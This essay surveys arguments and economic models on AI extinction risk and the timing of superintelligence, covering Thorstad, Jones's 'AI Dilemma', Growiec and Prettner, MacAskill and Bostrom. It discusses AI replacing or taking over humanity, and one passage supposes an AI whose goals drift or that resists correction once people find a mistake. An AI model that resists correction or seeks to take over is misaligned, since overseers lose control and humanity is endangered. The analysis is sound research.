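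Other critics deny that greater ability would give AI a right to take over. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) considers whether humans are "merely a transitional stage" and argues that "we should not abdicate our responsibilities". *Eigenism* proposes counting well-being only when it is connected to a community, so that millions of near-identical AIs would add little. This proposal avoids the argument for replacement, but it implies that an isolated person's happiness or misery counts for less, which is hard to accept.

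The impersonal case for caution can remain strong even if we value AI successors. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI replaces humanity, and its civilisation would be worth 90 percent as much as ours. The expected loss is 1 percent of the future's value, and preventing that loss would justify a delay of ten million years by Bostrom's reckoning. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* adds that a badly designed AI expanding through space could also wipe out other civilisations, which would be a greater loss than our own extinction. The happiness of AI successors would not compensate people alive today for being killed.

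### The time of perils

Bostrom's exchange rate works only if humanity can expect a very long future once it survives the present danger. Many philosophers who worry about extinction think it can. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, quotes Parfit's view that humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people act wisely in the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the "time of perils", imagined civilisations on many planets going through such a period. Each discovers science, quickly gains the power to destroy itself, and either learns to limit that power or dies.

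Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. His example is the Soviet submarine B-59, which American warships were trying to force to the surface during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. The captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough on the other three submarines in the group, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59 and refused. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six from all causes and one in ten from AI.

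In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks what happens if the danger never falls. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 0.9, two centuries 0.81, three 0.729, and so on. These chances add up to 9, so humanity can expect nine further centuries on average. In general, if each century is worth v and the risk per century is r, the expected value of the future is:

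v × (1 − r) / r

At a 20 percent risk the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth nearly a thousand.

Removing all the risk from this century is worth exactly one century, whatever r is. Removing a 10 percent risk adds a 10 percent chance of a future worth ten centuries, including this one, while removing a 20 percent risk adds a 20 percent chance of a future worth five. Greater danger now makes safety work more useful, but if the danger lasts, it also shortens the future that the work protects.

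Thorstad then assumes that the risk stays at 20 percent per century for a while and falls afterwards. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18, measured in centuries like this one.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
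| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the dangerous period has to be short, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 percent chance of death every day. The one who faces it for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad also doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. But if the world united, a country with 5 percent of the world's people would have only twenty times as many lives to care about, and India and China, with more than 15 percent each, would have less than seven times as many. Thorstad thinks risk would need to fall by a far larger factor. New safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth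 could also send one towards it.

The objection's biggest gap is AI, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), limits its conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI. Yet a superintelligence that could prevent wars and stop pandemics is probably the most plausible way for the risk to fall quickly and stay low. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligence would solve humanity's other existential threats. If they are right, AI's arrival is a large part of the danger and also the way out of it, so getting through that arrival safely is worth a great deal. If AI mainly makes weapons cheaper, Thorstad's more pessimistic figures are closer to the truth.

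A constant risk is also an extreme assumption. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion of one extinction model, a modeller agrees that risk is unlikely to stay the same over long eras and that a decaying risk would be more realistic. Cutting risk can also be worth a lot to someone who isn't confident that the danger will pass. Suppose a reader gives a 10 percent chance to the best case in the table, worth 160 centuries, and otherwise expects the danger to last fifty centuries. The cut in risk is still worth about 16 centuries. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger if the chance of lasting safety is tiny than if it is merely low.

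### Discounting the future

A discount rate reduces the weight of later benefits by a fixed percentage each year. This makes sense for money, which investors can invest at interest. Cowen argues that applying a discount rate to well-being gives absurd results, such as valuing a nickel today above saving the whole world a few centuries from now. He is roughly right about the numbers. If 8 billion lives are worth $10 million each, saving them all about 860 years from now is worth five cents today at a discount rate of 5 percent a year.

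Cowen also imagines astronauts who travel near the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged only a little. It would be strange to care less about their safety because their ship was faster.

The argument against discounting well-being merely because it comes later is strong. But people can also discount the future because it may never happen, which is another way of allowing for extinction risk. A discount rate of 0.1 percent a year has the same effect on the arithmetic as an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year.

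For each way of valuing the future, the table shows the longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. It assumes the next stage is so much better than the present that today's value can be ignored.

| What counts | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Constant value for a billion years, no discounting | 10 million years |
| Constant value, extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 10 years |
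| Constant value, discount rate of 1% a year | 1 year |
| Value growing 2% a year until a fixed, distant end | 6 months |
| Lives of people now alive, if success ends nearly all death | 15 months |

The last row uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. One percent of 8 billion people is 80 million, about as many as die in fifteen months at that rate.

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that his view could accommodate some discounting. Even with discounting, the number of lives lost through delay would be enormous. But a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year cuts the acceptable delay from 10 million years to ten years, so the most extreme case for caution holds only if the discount rate is almost exactly zero and the risk falls almost to nothing.

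The growth row depends on equally strong assumptions. It assumes that value keeps compounding until the end, which physics rules out for a long future, and that well-being rises as fast as income. Cowen himself told Wiblin that technology might make life twice as good and quite a bit longer, but not a hundred times better.

### Doubts about far effects and tiny chances

People cannot foresee most of the distant effects of their actions. Even stopping at a traffic light changes when people get home and which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. Cowen calls such effects "froth" and thinks they should not stop people from pursuing a goal large enough to stand out above them. He admits it is hard to bring about a particular benefit even 37 years ahead, and recommends building good institutions, which should help in many possible futures.

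The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than most, because extinction is permanent. A boost to growth can fade, and Cowen considers the weakest point of his book to be that progress may tend to reverse, leaving no lasting gain. The long-term effect of preventing extinction is less certain, since another disaster could follow, and it is often unclear whether a given policy would prevent extinction at all.

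MacAskill argued in 2020 that people today are probably not at the most influential time in history. Later generations may know more and have better opportunities to help. Money invested at 5 percent a year also grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so altruists who care about the long-term future should generally invest and let others act later. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2023), Mogensen calls MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous and criticises both of his main arguments. The advice to invest is also risky if superintelligence is near, because savings would be useless after a catastrophe.

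Huge numbers cause a different problem in expected-value calculations. An action with a one in 10^20 chance of saving 10^38 lives saves 10^18 lives in expectation, which is more than a hundred million times the number of people alive. A person who followed the calculation would let everyone on Earth die for that chance. Philosophers call this "fanaticism", and many take it as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere.

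Fanaticism can support speed as easily as caution. Bostrom's 2003 argument that existing people might live for billions of years favors speed even if the chance is small, because such long lives would be worth so much. One remedy is to ignore chances below some threshold, such as one in a million. But this rule would ignore a thousand separate dangers that each have a chance of one in two million, even though together they add up to about one in two thousand. Another remedy is to cap how much any outcome can be worth, which also limits how bad it is to lose a vast future.

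Neither remedy removes the worry about AI. Ord estimates the risk at one in ten, and people routinely take precautions against much smaller dangers. The fanaticism objection works better against claims that one person's tiny effect on the risk outweighs everything else that person could do.

### Whether a surviving future would be good

All these calculations treat survival as success, but humanity could survive and still waste most of its opportunities. William MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* is about this possibility. In *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), he multiplies the chance that humanity survives this century by how good the future would be if it does, as a share of the best feasible future.

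He illustrates this with an 80 percent chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is 10 percent as good as it could be. Removing all the risk adds 20 percentage points of survival, but that future has only a tenth of the best possible value, so the expected gain is 2 percent of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk gains 0.8 × 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

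The result depends heavily on the 10 percent. MacAskill defends it by arguing that the best futures are a narrow target, which later generations could miss through moral mistakes they never notice. Someone who would be nearly satisfied with a world free of today's worst problems might put the figure at 90 percent. Removing all the risk would then gain 18 percent, and perfecting the future only 8 percent. Even on MacAskill's view, a low figure doesn't mean a miserable future. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, yet it would hardly be barren.

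MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that it is unclear what anyone could do now to improve the distant future. His suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as making it controllable, and deciding carefully who may settle space and what rights digital minds have. He would aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can still find its way to a very good future, and not for any particular utopia.

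Rushing to launch superintelligence could make the future worse without lowering the chance of survival. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving either way, but a rushed launch lets a few people take control and halves the value of what follows. The expected loss is as large as if the chance of survival had fallen from 90 percent to 45 percent, but an estimate of extinction risk alone would not include it.

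### Counting the future on one side only

The value of the future is a reason for caution as well as a reason to launch superintelligence, but people commonly and mistakenly count it only in favour of launching. Someone might say, for example, that a 20 percent risk of extinction is acceptable because superintelligence would let trillions of people live wonderful lives. That may be a good reason to prefer launching to never launching. But those trillions could also live if humanity launched later, and they would have a better chance of doing so if the wait made the launch safer. Making the imagined future ten times larger makes failure ten times worse but doesn't change the number of people who die during the wait.

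Some people make this mistake by changing whose lives count halfway through. They use a person-affecting view to argue that delay kills people and that nobody is harmed by never being born, then count the lives of trillions of unborn people among the benefits of success. A simple way to check for this is to decide at the start whose lives count, and to count the same people when comparing launching now, launching later and never launching. Cowen accepted the general point in his seminar, saying that people who care about the future "can't be doing things that are going to wreck the future".

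Advocates of caution can make the opposite mistake. If trillions of future lives are the reason to avoid a 10 percent risk, they are also a reason not to ban superintelligence forever, unless humanity could reach that future without it.

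## Weighing economic growth and longer lives against extinction

After deciding whose lives count, someone still has to decide how much extra income or extra life would justify a given risk of extinction. Governments make a similar comparison on a smaller scale when they decide how much to spend on safer roads, using estimates of how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. Charles Jones applied the same method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

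### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, a "social planner" (an imaginary ruler who wants the greatest total welfare) chooses only how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent, but there is a small chance that the AI kills everyone. The planner then switches it off, and if humanity has survived, living standards stay permanently at the level they have reached. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

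Write g for the growth rate, δ for the hazard rate and T for the number of years. Expected welfare is then proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is the utility of the higher consumption, starting from today's level, c₀. Now suppose the AI has been running for a while and the planner considers one more year. That year raises consumption by a fraction g in every later year. It also brings a chance δ of losing all those later years. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The expected loss is then δ × v for every later year, so the planner should continue while δ × v is less than g, and stop when:

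v = g / δ

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent extinction hazard, the AI runs until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate do not affect this stopping point, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

The starting value of v comes from estimates of what Americans will pay for safety. These put the life of a 40-year-old with forty years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner therefore stops eventually, even if the hazard never changes.

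### How much risk the growth is worth

Utility curvature, or gamma, determines how fast v rises as consumption grows. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, v is 6 + ln c when gamma is 1 and 7c − 1 when gamma is 2. Economists call the first case log utility, and in it every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Raising v from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption with log utility, but only a 57 percent increase when gamma is 2.

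| Gamma | Years of AI at 1% hazard | Consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk | Years of AI at 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for making people 55 times richer if humanity survives. If running the AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction each year, the planner should stop when v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, reaches 5. Because v is already 6, the planner never runs the AI, whatever the degree of risk aversion (gamma).

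Faster growth makes a large difference only with log utility. If the AI raised growth to 30 percent a year with a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the log-utility planner would run it for 80 years and accept a 55 percent total risk. At a gamma of 2, the accepted risk would rise only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, because people would have enough sooner.

The sudden stop at a 2 percent hazard is sensitive to the value placed on a year of life. In a 2025 paper, Jones uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which lowers that value to about 4.5 years of consumption. With log utility and a 2 percent hazard, the planner would then run the AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent.

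### Why infinite income adds so little

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at adoption, and the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones then calculates the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income, death rate halved |
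|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At a gamma of 2, utility in this model is 7 − 1/c, so life today is worth 6 and life with infinite income is worth 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, immediate infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. In slides for a 2025 meeting, Jones illustrates the diminishing value of extra consumption by noting that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

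If gamma is 1 or less, utility can rise without limit, and infinite income justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a gamma above 1. With a gamma of 1.5, a fairly typical estimate, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10 percent for growth alone. But economists estimate gamma from choices at ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how people value consumption 55 times higher than today's.

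The ceiling might also rise. Houlden's extension of Jones's model, *The AI Dilemma*, mentions the economist Philip Trammell's objection that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics, so new products may raise the best life that money can buy. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk at a gamma of 2 would rise from 4.9 to 17 percent. The conclusion that abundance is worth little therefore assumes that AI mostly provides more of what rich people already have.

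### Why longer lives change the answer

Better medicine has a much larger effect than faster growth. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average, the acceptable risk at a gamma of 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. With the death rate halved but growth still at 2 percent, the acceptable risk would be 26 percent.

In this model, extra years of life don't lose value as they add up, apart from discounting, whereas extra income does. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Someone who faces a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes and δ of dying from AI survives T years with probability e^(−(m + δ)T). Survival depends only on the sum of m and δ, so a treatment that lowers m by 1 percentage point exactly offsets an AI that raises δ by the same amount. Bostrom makes the same kind of trade when he calculates how launching superintelligence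 affects life expectancy.

Medical gains smaller than Jones assumes would still raise the acceptable risk substantially. Cutting the death rate from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would raise life expectancy from 100 to 111 years and roughly double the acceptable risk, to 9.7 percent. Medicine is therefore the strongest argument for accepting risk in Jones's model. The argument's weakness is that the model compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so it counts every cure that people would never find without AI as a benefit of adoption.

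### Future generations

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite income but no medical progress, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a gamma of 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

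The 91 percent comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point a year faster forever. After 10,000 years, the extra growth alone would multiply the population by more than 10^21. If the number of births each year were constant instead, doubling everyone's lifespan would only double the population. A planner who doesn't discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent, which is still enormous but doesn't depend on endless population growth.

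harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, lets AI raise population growth directly, from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk is then 52 percent. A planner who took two such gambles would survive both less than a quarter of the time. When harsimony also makes each extra person count for less as the population grows, the figure falls to 36 percent or 8 percent, depending on how quickly the value of extra people declines.

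All these results treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but if only a tenth die, the survivors can have children and rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses birth rates to explain the difference. If 1 percent of people die each year from other causes and AI carries a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, AI adds only slightly to an individual's chance of dying. But the extinction risk matters much more to society, because births replace the people who die from other causes and nobody would be left to have children after an extinction.

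### Who would gamble

In Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a gamma of 2 and a 2 percent hazard, an American with average consumption would never run the AI. Someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and would run it for more than five years, accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction. Someone with twice the average would refuse even at a 1 percent hazard.

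The model works badly for the poorest people, though. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, and at a gamma of 2, utility falls below zero when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and few of them would rather be dead. Poverty may make people readier to gamble for higher incomes, as the model implies, but its results don't show how much risk people in poor countries would accept.

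People with a low gamma also gamble more, and Jones suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may be among them. This could matter a great deal, because for the same growth, a planner with log utility accepts seven times the risk that one with a gamma of 2 does.

### Invented hazards and uneven gains

Jones calls the hazard rates of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", but the planner's decision depends on them. The planner runs AI only if the hazard is below g/6, or about 1.7 percent at 10 percent growth, and nobody knows whether the real hazard is above or below that threshold. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

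The richer model avoids this problem by calculating a cutoff that readers can compare with their own estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a gamma of 2, both figures are above the cutoff if AI only raises economic growth, but well below it if AI also halves the death rate. A typical researcher's estimate is therefore compatible with either decision.

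The model also gives everyone the same gains. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect most gains to go to a small group of owners unless governments redistribute them. If only a tenth of the population got 10 percent growth and everyone else stayed at 2 percent, the acceptable risk at a gamma of 2 would fall from 4.9 to about 0.5 percent. It would be lower still if that tenth were already rich. Ruan adds that a measure of consumption and survival leaves out much of what would make life after advanced AI good.

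A single planner counts everyone's losses, but competing companies or countries may count only their own. In a model with two competitors, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the planner deploy AI only if its value exceeds:

(I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π

Here I is the cost of deployment, π is the chance of success, and D is each competitor's loss in a catastrophe. If I is 10, D is 100 and π is 90 percent, the planner deploys once the value reaches about 33. A competitor who counted only its own loss would deploy at about 22, even if it had no fear of losing the race. So we can infer little about the risk competitors will actually take from the risk the planner would accept.

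### Growth without AI, and safety during a pause

In Jones's simpler model, all growth stops when the planner switches off the AI. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and has the danger arrive gradually. If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, a planner with nearly log utility then runs it for 15 years instead of 37. A planner with a gamma of 2 or 3 never runs it. If the AI brings 30 percent growth, ordinary growth makes much less difference.

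Growth and danger may also arrive at different times, as Jones expects because of weak links. If weak links held growth to 5 percent while the hazard stayed at 1 percent, the planner would run the AI only while v was below 5. Since v starts at 6, the planner would never run it, even though 5 percent is more than twice the normal growth rate.

Safety research could instead reduce the danger before the growth begins. Houlden tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard by 5 or 10 percent, for example from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If 30 percent growth is expected afterward, the pause is worthwhile only when gamma is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls by 10 percent. The pause raises the value of the future by at most 3.3 percent and lowers it by at most about 0.4 percent.

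Houlden also looks for the best length of pause, assuming that safety research keeps lowering the hazard for as long as the pause lasts. If it lowers the hazard by 10 percent a year, a five-year pause reduces it from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The original table of results suggested that most planners should not pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had found only the best choice among similar ones, not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in cases where the table showed no pause, so the published table understates the case for pausing. The corrected results still depend on the assumed speed of safety research, for which Houlden had no data.

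### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2025, revised April 2026) reaches a far more cautious conclusion. If gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and growth is 30 percent after AI takes over economic decisions, it finds that a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. That limit rises to 45 percent with log utility and falls to about 0.001 percent at a gamma of 2.

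Growiec and Prettner's result differs from Jones's mostly because their calculation puts a much higher value on life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. At a gamma of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calculation. With Jones's consumption figure, a 40-year-old's remaining life would be worth nearly $700 million instead of $10 million. Using Jones's value of 6 in Growiec and Prettner's calculation, with everything else the same, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent figure therefore deserves little weight unless someone can defend such a high value of life.

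Their treatment of delayed danger is more useful. Jones's richer model has a single moment of risk, after which humanity is safe from AI. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI could start with good goals and still cause extinction later, because its goals change or it resists correction when people discover a mistake. In their main case, the planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. Discounting explains this odd result. At 3 percent a year, everything after year 196 carries only about 0.28 percent of the total weight. If the danger instead keeps rising as the economy grows, the planner never accepts the AI.

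They also doubt that gamma measures the right thing. It describes how people spread their consumption over time, which may not determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The decision may not follow typical preferences anyway. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make it, and think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk.

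### What reducing the risk is worth

Someone who expects companies to build AI regardless of the results of economic models can still ask how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year.

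This simple calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk. In Jones's main case, AI brings a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years, and no amount of spending can eliminate more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be eliminated. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This result counts only people alive now. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

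Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The average best share was 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the simulations it was at least 1 percent, but in 33 percent the best amount was zero. Spending is worthwhile, roughly, when this product is greater than 1:

share of removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP × years of spending × value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP

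In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and Jones's planner would spend nothing. Jones's slides list the effectiveness of safety spending as an open question, and the answer matters more here than small changes in the value of life.

Growiec and Prettner get larger figures. With log utility, they find it worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Such a sacrifice is possible because consumption in their model grows 30 percent a year, so people would be back at today's living standard in about seven years. An economy growing at ordinary rates could not give up that much.

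Actual spending has been much lower. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of $50 million for work on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, less than a millionth of world product. Spending has grown since, but 1 percent of world product is more than 10,000 times the 2020 amount. Safety research could not use that much money quickly, because it also needs trained people and access to advanced models.

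## Choosing between launching, waiting and never launching

Jones's richer model leaves out the option of launching superintelligence later, when it may be safer. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching now, launching later and never launching, counting only the interests of people alive today. He leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

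Bostrom argued in 2003 that existing people have a reason to hurry. The same argument appears in *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the 2026 paper adds numbers to it.

### Surgery and the 97 percent threshold

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that keeps growing. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die first. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

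Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, since everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. His answer leaves out the difference between everyone dying in turn and humanity dying out.

His first model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

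(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The general formula is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

| Remaining years after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
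| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row assumes that superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing turns out to be very hard to treat. Most of the 97 percent therefore comes from the assumption that AI defeats ageing. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because it doesn't account for a fall in accidents or for more radical possibilities such as mind uploading.

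Bostrom writes in the PDF of the paper that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the version he posted for discussion he writes "becomes plausible". The weaker wording fits his models better, because how soon is reasonable depends on how fast safety improves.

### A rule for waiting

Suppose a person wants the best chance of living to see a successful launch. That chance is the probability of surviving until the launch multiplied by the probability that the launch goes well. Let P be the risk of catastrophe at launch, s the proportion by which that risk falls each year, and m the yearly chance of dying while waiting.

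Another year of waiting reduces the chance of surviving until the launch by a proportion m. In the same year, P falls by s × P, so the chance of a good launch rises from 1 − P to 1 − P + sP. As a proportion, this is a gain of sP / (1 − P). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as:

s × P / (1 − P) > m

The time to launch is when P has fallen to m / (m + s). This simplifies Bostrom's model by giving no value to the years before the launch and treating success as permanent safety. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with an earlier model of the same kind, which weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against a background risk of extinction.

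Suppose, using invented numbers, that the launch risk is 50 percent today and falls continuously at 20 percent a year. People die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, which matches Bostrom's 40 remaining years, and humanity faces a background risk of extinction of 0.1 percent a year.

| Years waited | Launch risk | Yearly gain from waiting longer | Chance that a person alive today sees a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives |
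|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 18% | 4.5% | 72% | 81% |
| 7.5 | 11% | 2.5% | 74% | 88% |
| 15 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 23 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 56% | 97% |
| 40 | 0.02% | 0.003% | 37% | 96% |

Someone who cares only about living to see a success should launch after about 7.5 years, when the risk is 11 percent. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 23 years, until the risk is 0.5 percent. They can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by more than fifteen years about when to launch, because the first person compares the launch risk with ordinary mortality and the second compares it with the much smaller chance of extinction from other causes.

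The rule also explains why a single government might launch too early for everyone else. If it estimates a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, then by its own calculation it should launch at a risk of about 5 percent, almost ten times the risk that is best for humanity.

A constant background hazard eventually kills everyone, so even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching, unless the world becomes safe without superintelligence. If the background hazard m fell to zero, waiting would always be worthwhile as long as the launch was still getting safer.

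### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom's full timing model also counts the years people live before the launch and the deaths that continue after it. In this model, the time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s). With the numbers from the illustration, that means waiting 7.7 years instead of 7.5. Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, including these:

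| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, waiting a year reduces it by only half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die. If it falls by 90 percent a year, a short wait removes most of it. The longest waits are favoured between these extremes, when the risk is high and safety improves steadily but slowly.

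One figure in Bostrom's table is wrong. For an initial risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an initial risk of 80 percent. His formula gives about 31 years.

The figure of 1,400 years strongly affects the choice between launching and never launching, but has little effect on when to launch. Replacing it with a million years moves the best launch date in the illustration by only about two months, because a failed launch loses whatever a successful one would gain. A much smaller benefit does affect the timing, since the best wait would be about 13 years if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

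### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications one after another. This table follows two cases in which the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay at 20% initial risk | Best delay at 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also make life after success twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
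| Also add risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

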